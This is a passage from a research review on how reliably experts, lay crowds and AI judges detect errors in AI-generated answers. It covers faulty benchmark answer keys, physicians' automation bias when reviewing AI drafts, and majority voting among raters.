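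Other groups of experts have agreed less. The raters of scientific reports in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on 55% of their comparisons, and agreement among the three physicians who checked medication answers in Hannover had an alpha of only 0.486.

### Errors in expert-written tests

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in many fields. In July 2025 FutureHouse published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. The audit covered 321 questions without images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Independent experts and FutureHouse's own AI agent for searching scientific literature compared the answers with published research. They found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on how one interpreted the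 question.

An answer that contradicts the literature isn't necessarily wrong, because papers can be mistaken too. One dispute, about what snakeflies eat, depended partly on whether these insects had ever lived in New Zealand. According to a reference book, people introduced them there around 1900, but they never became established. An expert could easily get such a detail wrong and still answer correctly.

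The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, responded with their own checks in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). They reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the argument may therefore be about how many objections it takes to call an answer wrong. Requiring only one objection catches more bad answers but also rejects more good ones. If three reviewers each independently object to 5% of sound answers by mistake, about 14% of sound answers will receive at least one objection.

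The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers probably increased the share of wrong answers by keeping only questions that leading AI models had failed, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

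In a hypothetical example, specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a model correctly answers 80% of both the sound and the faulty questions. It is marked wrong on 190 of the 950 sound questions and on almost all of the 50 faulty ones, where a correct answer doesn't match the key. The test keeps only the questions the model is marked wrong on, which leaves about 240, and 21% of them are faulty, up from 5%. If the model answered 95% of the questions correctly, more than half of the remaining questions would be faulty.

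Coding benchmarks can have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software tasks, and a model passes a task if its solution passes a set of tests. Developers had screened the tasks for quality. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed to solve them. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

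The share for the whole set is probably lower, because problems that models fail are more likely to have bad tests. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, so at least 16% of the full set has flawed tests. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, although other people can check whether a test rejects working code. In 2026, another OpenAI audit found flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding test.

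In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That figure covers the whole test, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, but an error in a problem doesn't always make its final answer wrong.

All of these tests are unusually hard, so the rates for everyday questions are probably lower. The results still show that a specialist's approval of an answer key is weak evidence that the key is right.

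### What a faulty key does to a rater's score

An expert's score is the rate at which their answers agree with the answer key, so the agreement formula for raters of different accuracy also gives the expected score when the key contains errors. If an expert answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly and the key is independently wrong on 10% of them, the expert's measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82.

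| Out of 1,000 questions | Key is right (900) | Key is wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert is right (900) | 810, scored as right | 90, scored as wrong |
| Expert is wrong (100) | 90, scored as wrong | 10, scored as right |

Half of the expert's 180 apparent mistakes are actually errors in the key. Even a perfect expert would score only 90%.

A faulty key also makes the gap between experts and laypeople look smaller. A layperson who is right 60% of the time would score 58% on the same key, so a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 24. But if experts share the misconceptions behind the key's errors, the gap can look wider than it is.

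Researchers can correct for independent errors in an answer key if they know its error rate e, because true accuracy equals (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). The accuracy of the correction depends on how well they know e. Agnoli and colleagues used a similar correction when they studied Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results. A classifier labelled 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. Two people then checked 100 statements by hand, and the classifier's labels matched theirs for 76% of the statements they judged supported and 91% of those they judged unsupported.

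Correcting for these mistakes raised the estimate to 56.7%. It also widened the uncertainty range from 46–48% to 45–69%, because the correction relied on so few hand-checked statements. The corrected estimate still depends on the two people's verdicts being right.

### Why experts disagree, and what helps

Two experts may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because they understood the criteria differently, because they filled in missing information with different assumptions, or because they made different but defensible professional judgements. Panel votes, adjudication (in which the raters or another expert re-examine a disputed case) and detailed rubrics each work better for some of these problems than for others.

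| Reason for the disagreement | Panel vote | Adjudication | Detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater made a mistake | Works unless most of the panel made the same mistake | Works if someone produces the evidence | Helps if it lists the point the rater missed |
| The criteria are vague | Produces a verdict but leaves the criteria vague | Settles this case but not the next one | Usually the best remedy |
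| Information is missing | Counts guesses about what is missing | Can reveal that the raters imagined different situations | Can state what raters should assume |
| Professionals reasonably differ | Hides the minority view | Can record that both views are defensible | May turn one group's preference into the rule |

In HealthBench, missing or ambiguous information seems to matter more to disagreement between graders than medical controversy does. Physicians had separately labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, but in only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Physicians may find it easy to agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently.

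But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so a few eccentric graders weren't responsible. Physicians may also be inconsistent with themselves, but none of them graded the same case twice, so this couldn't be measured. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists repeated their own earlier verdict only 53% of the time.

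Specific criteria can raise agreement. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared an automatic evaluator of health advice with a panel of six experts. The evaluator's kappa with the panel rose from 0.431 when it used general principles to 0.787 when it used detailed rubrics. HealthBench's graders already had written criteria, which may be why differences in the criteria's wording explained so little of their disagreement. Higher agreement doesn't prove higher accuracy, though, because the rubric itself may contain a mistake.

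Discussion can increase agreement faster than accuracy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), groups of three AI models labeled texts from finance, law and biomedicine, then read each other's reasons and reconsidered. Within two rounds the models agreed almost perfectly. Their accuracy also improved, but they still got some texts wrong that at least one model had first labeled correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its labels, even when the others were right, while two other models sometimes abandoned correct ones. Human panels may behave differently, but a stubborn or persuasive member could have the same effect on them, so a study should record each expert's verdict before any discussion.

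Review can also improve the questions. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with patient records, 11 physicians reviewed 100 tasks. Their comments led to revisions, and each task needed full approval before it entered the test. This process can fix vague wording and missing details that a vote would leave in place. But the final approval isn't independent agreement, because the reviewers had helped shape the tasks.

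Some disagreements between experts should remain on record. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of Humanity's Last Exam, keeps a separate set of disputed questions for specialists to work on. Researchers who measure error detection with such a test can exclude those questions from the hit and false alarm rates and report separately how experts divided on them.

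## Why do experts miss errors they know enough to catch?

Experts can miss an error they know enough to catch if they fail to read the answer closely, recall the relevant fact, doubt the answer, check it or act on what they find. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where physicians made far more mistakes when given wrong advice than when given right advice. In some experiments, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but didn't eliminate it.

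### Four faulty drafts

Doctors increasingly answer patients' messages by editing a draft that an AI has written. Biro and colleagues simulated this work for a 2025 study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports:

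- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms, which pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis. Primary care physicians learn the warning signs of ketoacidosis and blood clots in their training, so most of those who missed them probably knew enough to catch them. It is less clear whether they knew enough to catch the vaccination error, because a physician who hadn't kept up with the guidance might have believed the draft.

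Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent it unedited. Since 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited the text without properly correcting the error.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 95% of the physicians agreed afterwards that the AI drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. The physicians had some reason to trust the drafts, since 14 of the 18 had no significant error. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing so many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant.

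The study had no control group of physicians who wrote their own replies to the same messages, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the AI drafts caused. Some physicians might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without a draft, but it's very unlikely that they would have misspelled the same drug in the same way.

### Where detection breaks down

The ketoacidosis draft shows what each step requires.

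| Step | What the physician had to do |
|---|---|
| Read closely | Take in the child's symptoms as well as the draft's explanation of them |
| Recall | Remember that these symptoms can mean ketoacidosis |
| Doubt | Consider that the stomach bug might be the wrong explanation |
| Check | Look at the child's record or contact the family |
| Act | Replace the reply with one that sends the child for urgent care |

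Biro and colleagues' counts don't show which step failed, but other experiments give some idea.

An eye-tracking study of mammography found that AI can slightly reduce how closely experts look. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixated less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47) and for less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These differences are small, so they probably explain little of the drop in hit rate.

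Part of the fall may have happened because readers had become more reluctant to call anything cancer in the second round, rather than because the tool missed those cancers. That reluctance could also explain why, when the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% without AI.

Experts may also fail to recall what they know about common mistakes. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians each reviewed eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some physicians that they came from an AI. Two of the X-rays showed disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to miss it. On both, physicians did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice. Some may never have learned that disease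 is missed in these places, but others probably knew and didn't think of it once they had another diagnosis in mind.

Asking experts whether an AI is wrong doesn't always make them doubt it enough. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) showed ten physicians in Japan the histories of 20 patients, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The physicians had three minutes per case to say whether the right diagnosis was on the list. It was missing in half of the cases. The physicians recognised 36 of 100 wrong lists and rejected 13 of 100 right ones, for a balanced accuracy of 61.5% and a d' of about 0.77. Their c was about 0.74, which means they were reluctant to call a list wrong.

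But the physicians probably missed some of these errors because they didn't know enough to catch them. They could give up to three diagnoses of their own for each patient, and included the right one only 41.5% of the time.

Experts may not check an answer even when they doubt it. In one of Gaube and colleagues' X-rays, overlapping ribs looked like a nodule and could mislead a reader. Magnifying the image and adjusting its contrast should have revealed the real problems, but accuracy was low even when the advice was correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify. Yet experts also skip easy checks, as lawyers do when they file invented citations.

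Finally, experts may notice that advice is poor and follow it anyway. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study rated wrong advice lower in quality than right advice, but the wrong advice still made their diagnoses much less accurate. They also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI, much as Shekar and colleagues' physicians did with AI answers. The label made no significant difference to the radiologists' diagnoses, so a general distrust of AI did little to protect them from wrong advice.

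### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

Experience clearly helped in an experiment on mammograms, but only the most senior radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

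| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The very experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The group had only five people, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The experiment also used a simulated AI that was wrong on 30% of the later images, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out.

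Gaube and colleagues compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of the radiologists were right both times, compared with 17% of the others. These shares imply that radiologists gave the right diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians did in about 38%.

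But radiologists also did better than the other physicians with right advice, so the gap between right and wrong advice was no smaller for them. They did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but none of the personal characteristics measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

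Neither experiment included a condition without advice, so the gaps combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The mammography study from Nottingham had such a baseline, and its readers did worse with an AI that missed a cancer than with no AI. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals also fell below their own baseline when the AI's recommendations were wrong.

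*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether written advice from a chatbot has the same effect. In this randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

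Half of the physicians received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The physicians who received the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who did not. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors did not lower scores on the other three, physicians scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

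A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to make physicians more doubtful when they needed to be. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The rating combined the assessments of three AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

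The result suggests that some physicians could reject an error once something prompted them to doubt it. But the traffic light also showed them which recommendations to suspect, so they may have relied on it more than on their own knowledge.

Both trials randomised what the physicians saw, not how experienced they were, so their main results can't show whether senior physicians coped better. Experience partly protects against wrong advice about medical images, but it is still unclear whether it also protects against errors in chatbot answers.

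### What do experts' edits show?

Experts correct many errors in AI drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes written by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined AI-drafted notes from 200 consultations and found that clinicians edited clinical facts, such as symptoms and prescriptions, more often than style. Some of these edits corrected discrepancies. Clinicians who took part in a consultation can compare the note with what they remember, which makes these errors easier to catch than a false claim about medicine.

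Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that doctors don't simply copy AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care. Physicians' notes did not detectably differ between consultations with and without PreA's help. However, this result can't show whether the physicians noticed PreA's errors.

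*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of patient messages, but it is less informative about errors than its size suggests because it didn't observe clinicians editing AI drafts. Researchers at Dartmouth collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. According to the paper, clinicians had written the replies, and the hospital network did not allow the researchers to use their models for live messages, although Dartmouth's news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that already uses AI to draft replies. The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations for training and tested the models on three sets with a total of 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

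For each test message, Seegmiller and colleagues compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply. A judge model estimated how much text a clinician would have to delete from the draft, and how much they would have to add, to match the reply. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

They then tested one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, using 40 messages that three experts had each answered. The score was only 0.24. Most of these replies were presumably sound, so most of the edits would have reflected differences in judgement or preference rather than errors. An AI draft that a clinician edits heavily may also be sound.

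Some differences do matter to patients. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas models without special prompts or training did so in 2%. A draft that leaves out such a question can lead to a missed diagnosis even if it contains no false statements.

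Edits made in live use are also hard to interpret. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The physician who changed the fewest words may have missed errors, received better drafts or cared less about wording. To tell which, researchers would need to know, as Biro and colleagues did, which drafts contained errors and whether the edits fixed them.

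### Paid graders and working professionals

The experts in MEDHALU, the study of deliberately wrong health answers, were paid graders whose only task was to find errors. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study had to get replies ready to send, which is closer to ordinary clinical work.

| | MEDHALU's experts | Biro and colleagues' physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Say whether each answer is wrong | Edit a draft and send it |
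| Share of answers with an error | About 74% | 22% (4 of 18) |
| Share of errors caught | About 60% to 78%, depending on the question set | About a third |

The physicians caught a much smaller share of errors, even though all of them were practising and many of the MEDHALU experts had only an undergraduate degree. The studies used different questions, errors and scoring methods, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the task. But there are good reasons to expect the task to matter.

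Graders are asked whether an answer is wrong, so they have reason to doubt it from the start, and if they keep finding errors, they have reason to keep looking. Professionals who receive mostly sound drafts learn that checking usually finds nothing. Checking also delays their other work, so they may never start looking for errors. Even graders told to find errors can miss many of them, as OpenAI's code reviewers did.

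These conditions could lower an expert's hit rate without any loss of knowledge. Suppose the expert in the first worked example, who had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, was grading answers. At work, questioning one sound draft in five would be impractical, so the same expert raises their threshold until they question only one in 50. If d' stays the same, their hit rate falls to about 36%. Among 1,000 drafts with 100 errors, they would now catch 36 errors instead of 80, but question only 18 sound drafts instead of 180. Tiredness or hurried reading could also reduce d', and they would then catch even fewer errors.

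Seegmiller and colleagues also treated paid and everyday work as different conditions. They paid four clinicians to write "ideal" replies without the usual limits on time and resources, guided by a list of what a good reply might contain. They compared these with replies that 196 clinicians had sent to patients during their normal work. The ideal replies tended to include more empathy and more advice about what to do if symptoms changed. The list may account for some of this difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

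A working professional may catch a larger share of errors than a grader does. A doctor who knows the patient may notice that a draft ignores an allergy or an earlier illness that a grader with only the question and answer could not know about. The best way to measure the difference would be to give similar doctors the same drafts and full patient records, and randomly assign each doctor either to grade the drafts or to answer the patients within normal working hours.

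## Can more raters, more time or AI help replace expertise?

A vote among laypeople can match an expert if most of them can spot the error and their mistakes are independent. If most of them miss the error, adding voters makes the result worse. Extra time helps only if people use it well. AI judges seem to agree with laypeople more than with experts.

### How many laypeople equal one expert?

On MedicationQA, the questions about drugs in MEDHALU, Agarwal and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 61% for laypeople and 73% for experts. A majority vote of seven laypeople would be about as accurate as one expert if each layperson had a 61% chance of judging any given answer correctly and their mistakes were independent. The probability that exactly four of the seven are right is 35 × 0.61⁴ × 0.39³, or 28.7%, where 35 is the number of ways to choose the four. The probabilities for exactly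 five, six and seven are 27.0%, 14.1% and 3.1%, so the majority would be right about 73% of the time.

This calculation assumes that 61% is an individual layperson's score. If it were instead the result of a vote among the three laypeople who read each batch, an individual would be right only about 57% of the time, and it would take 17 people voting to reach 73%. Voting also helps experts, and three of them would reach 82% if their mistakes were independent.

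The table shows how often the majority is right under three different assumptions about the voters.

| Number of voters | Each is right on 61% of all answers | Each has a 40% chance of seeing a convincing error | Each is right 70% of the time on seven answers in ten, and 40% on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 40% | 61% |
| 3 | 66% | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 73% | 29% | 70% |
| 25 | 87% | 15% | 73% |
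| 101 | 99% | 2% | 71% |

The 40% case is realistic, since only 42% of participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey rejected the wrong advice about chest pain. If seven such people voted, the majority would reject it about a third of the time.

The last column is probably closest to real life, because some errors are more convincing than others. Individual voters are still right 61% of the time on average, but the majority's accuracy peaks at about 73% with 23 people and then slowly falls towards 70%. A very large crowd is almost always right about the easier answers and almost always wrong about the harder ones.

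Majority voting can also reduce false alarms more than it increases the share of errors caught. A layperson caught an estimated 55% of the wrong answers on MedicationQA and flagged 33% of the correct ones. If laypeople made mistakes independently, a majority vote of seven would catch 61% of the wrong answers and flag 17% of the correct ones. The experts' estimated rates were 73% and 27%, so the panel would have about the same balanced accuracy as an expert but miss more errors. If only three of the seven had to flag an answer, the panel would catch 85% of wrong answers but also flag 42% of correct ones.

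Requiring a majority works especially badly when people rarely object. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study called 13% of low-accuracy medical answers invalid, and 5% of high-accuracy ones. A majority vote among seven such people would reject fewer than 1% of the low-accuracy answers. If a single objection were enough, the group would reject 62% of the low-accuracy answers, but also 30% of the high-accuracy ones.

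All these figures depend on raters making mistakes independently, which is unlikely when everyone reads the same persuasive answer. Repeated votes from one AI model are an extreme example of shared mistakes. When Tseng and colleagues had GPT-4o label specialist texts five times and took the most common label, accuracy rose only from 67.8% to 68.5%. Five independent raters with the same starting accuracy would reach about 81% on yes/no questions. Laypeople differ from each other more than five runs of one model do, but they often have the same gaps in knowledge.

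### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

Small groups of laypeople have done well at judging news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested 1,128 Americans on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening sentences alone, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half of the participants also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article online.

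The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average rating from eight laypeople who saw the publisher correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 laypeople the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation among fact-checkers.

This comparison favours the crowd, though, because it compares the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers but compares the fact-checkers with each other individually. Averaging removes some of each person's random error. If the three were typical, a fourth fact-checker should correlate with their average at about 0.72. The crowd of 22 therefore came close to matching a professional but probably didn't beat one.

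Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could separate articles that most fact-checkers called true from the rest. The area under the curve was 0.86 for a crowd of 26 laypeople who saw the publisher. Under the bell-curve model, the crowd would catch about 78% of the articles that weren't true and wrongly flag about 22% of the true ones. The area was at least 0.90 when all three fact-checkers agreed, but 0.74 to 0.78 when they didn't.

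This result may not carry over to technical answers, for several reasons. Many people know enough about politics to find a headline implausible, even if they can't say exactly what is wrong with it. But a panel whose members have never heard of Actrapid can't work out that it is insulin and not a painkiller, however many people join. Knowing the publisher also helped a little with news, whereas a chatbot gives its right and wrong answers under the same name and in much the same style. And a headline makes a claim that people can doubt, while a legal answer that omits a deadline may contain no false claim to notice.

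A panel of informed people might need fewer members. When Allen and colleagues used only participants with above-median political knowledge, they needed about half as many to match the agreement among fact-checkers. But with 26 people, the selected group was not significantly better than an ordinary crowd.

Large platforms already use crowds to check posts. *Trust the crowd* (2026) describes how X's Community Notes shows a volunteer's fact-check once a diverse group of users agrees it is helpful. Volunteers choose which posts to check, whereas Allen and colleagues assigned articles to people at random. If chatbot answers were checked the way Community Notes checks posts, an error that nobody suspected would never reach a vote. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) suggests that citations make these notes more helpful, which doesn't necessarily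 mean the notes are accurate.

### Qualities that need less technical knowledge

Judging some qualities of an answer may require less expertise than judging its accuracy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models rated the conversations using four sets of questions with 21 items in total.

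The experts' median kappa across items was 0.58, with larger disagreements counting more heavily. They agreed well on visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's experiences (0.76), but much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29).

Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, and it was reliable on every item where the experts agreed well with one another. Crowd workers were less reliable than the models, and their agreement with experts was only weakly related to how much the experts agreed with one another. The correlation across items was 0.17 for crowd workers, compared with 0.67 for the models. An AI judge may therefore be a better substitute for experts than a crowd when rating clearly defined features of a conversation.

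The comparison uses the median of the three experts' ratings, which gives Gemini the same kind of advantage that Allen and colleagues' crowd had. There was also no independent ground truth. A model that recognises advice in a reply may not identify whether the advice is correct.

### Do laypeople check answers when they can?

Many people either check everything or check nothing. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three randomly chosen questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could click a button to search Google or use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

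Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the chatbot itself questions.

The table shows which factors were associated with rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers (hits) and its correct answers (false alarms), after adjusting for the other factors.

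| Factor | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | More | More |
| Trusting chatbots in general | Fewer | Fewer |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | Fewer | Fewer |
| Seeing a chatbot with a warm, enthusiastic style | Fewer | Fewer, but not quite significantly |
| Visiting more AI sources | No significant difference | Fewer |
| Visiting more ordinary websites | No significant difference | No significant difference |

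Most of these factors raised or lowered hits and false alarms together, as a change of threshold would. Participants rated each question's difficulty after answering it, so some may have decided that a question was hard only after finding conflicting sources.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the warm style increased agreement with wrong answers, roughly doubling the odds. Its estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was almost as large, but only the effect on wrong answers was statistically significant. That difference in significance is weak evidence that warmth matters more when a chatbot is wrong.

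Knowing about chatbots may help people tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. Participants who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less likely to when it was right. Participants who generally used more AI sources besides the chatbot were also more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they used more than usual, so the difference may be due to the kind of person who consults several AI tools rather than to consulting them.

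The researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so checking may work better on other questions. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, for France, but many sources give 2000, for Estonia. Some participants marked as wrong may have checked carefully and reached a defensible answer.

Searching online also backfired in a 2024 experiment that Yazan and colleagues review, making people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news as true. In another experiment they review, people answering medical questions with AI help did better if they also searched the web, but still did worse than people without AI.

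More effort doesn't always bring closer attention. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and accepted wrong answers that were well written. But the tasks and rating forms both changed between rounds, so tiredness may not be the only reason.

### AI judges and explanations

An AI judge could give laypeople a second opinion, but it may tend to pick the same answers they do. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 and ten laypeople per field judged the same pairs.

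| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Laypeople with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 often preferred the more detailed answer and overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful. One dietitian objected to an answer that didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. If laypeople and GPT-4 tend to prefer the same kinds of answers, GPT-4's vote adds less independent information to a lay panel than an expert's vote would.

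The study is small, though. All the percentages involving GPT-4 are multiples of 4, as they would be if each counted agreement on 25 questions. In that case, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert would have changed the result for one question in each field. The gap between laypeople and experts would be four or five questions per field, although Szymanski and colleagues report it as highly significant. The study also collected preference votes, so it gives no hit or false alarm rates.

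AI explanations can save time but also mislead. In a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, described by Yazan and colleagues, people checked claims faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately. But their accuracy fell when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Similarly, AI critics help code reviewers find bugs but also report some that don't exist.

Agarwal and colleagues tried the reverse, using experts' explanations to help an AI. GPT-4 alone had a balanced accuracy of 64% on MedicationQA, slightly above the laypeople's 61%. Adding an expert's written reasons to each question and answer raised GPT-4's plain accuracy on HealthQA, the short general health questions, from 57% to 81%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. GPT-4 had started flagging almost everything, which raises plain accuracy in this collection. Its estimated hit rate rose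 from 47% to 99%, and its estimated false alarm rate rose from 13% to 73%.

The reasons seem to have helped more on MedicationQA. GPT-4's estimated hit rate rose from 45% to 59%, while its false alarm rate stayed at about 17%, although these estimates are less consistent with the paper's other figures. Its balanced accuracy of 71% was slightly below the experts' 73%, and an expert still had to read each answer and write the reasons.

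## When experts vote for the answer they prefer, do correct answers win?

Correct answers probably win more often when the voters are experts, but no study found so far has measured how often. The public leaderboards that rank AI models by expert votes don't record which answers were correct. Experts who explain their votes do mention errors, but many choose an answer for its detail or clarity.

### From votes to a ranking

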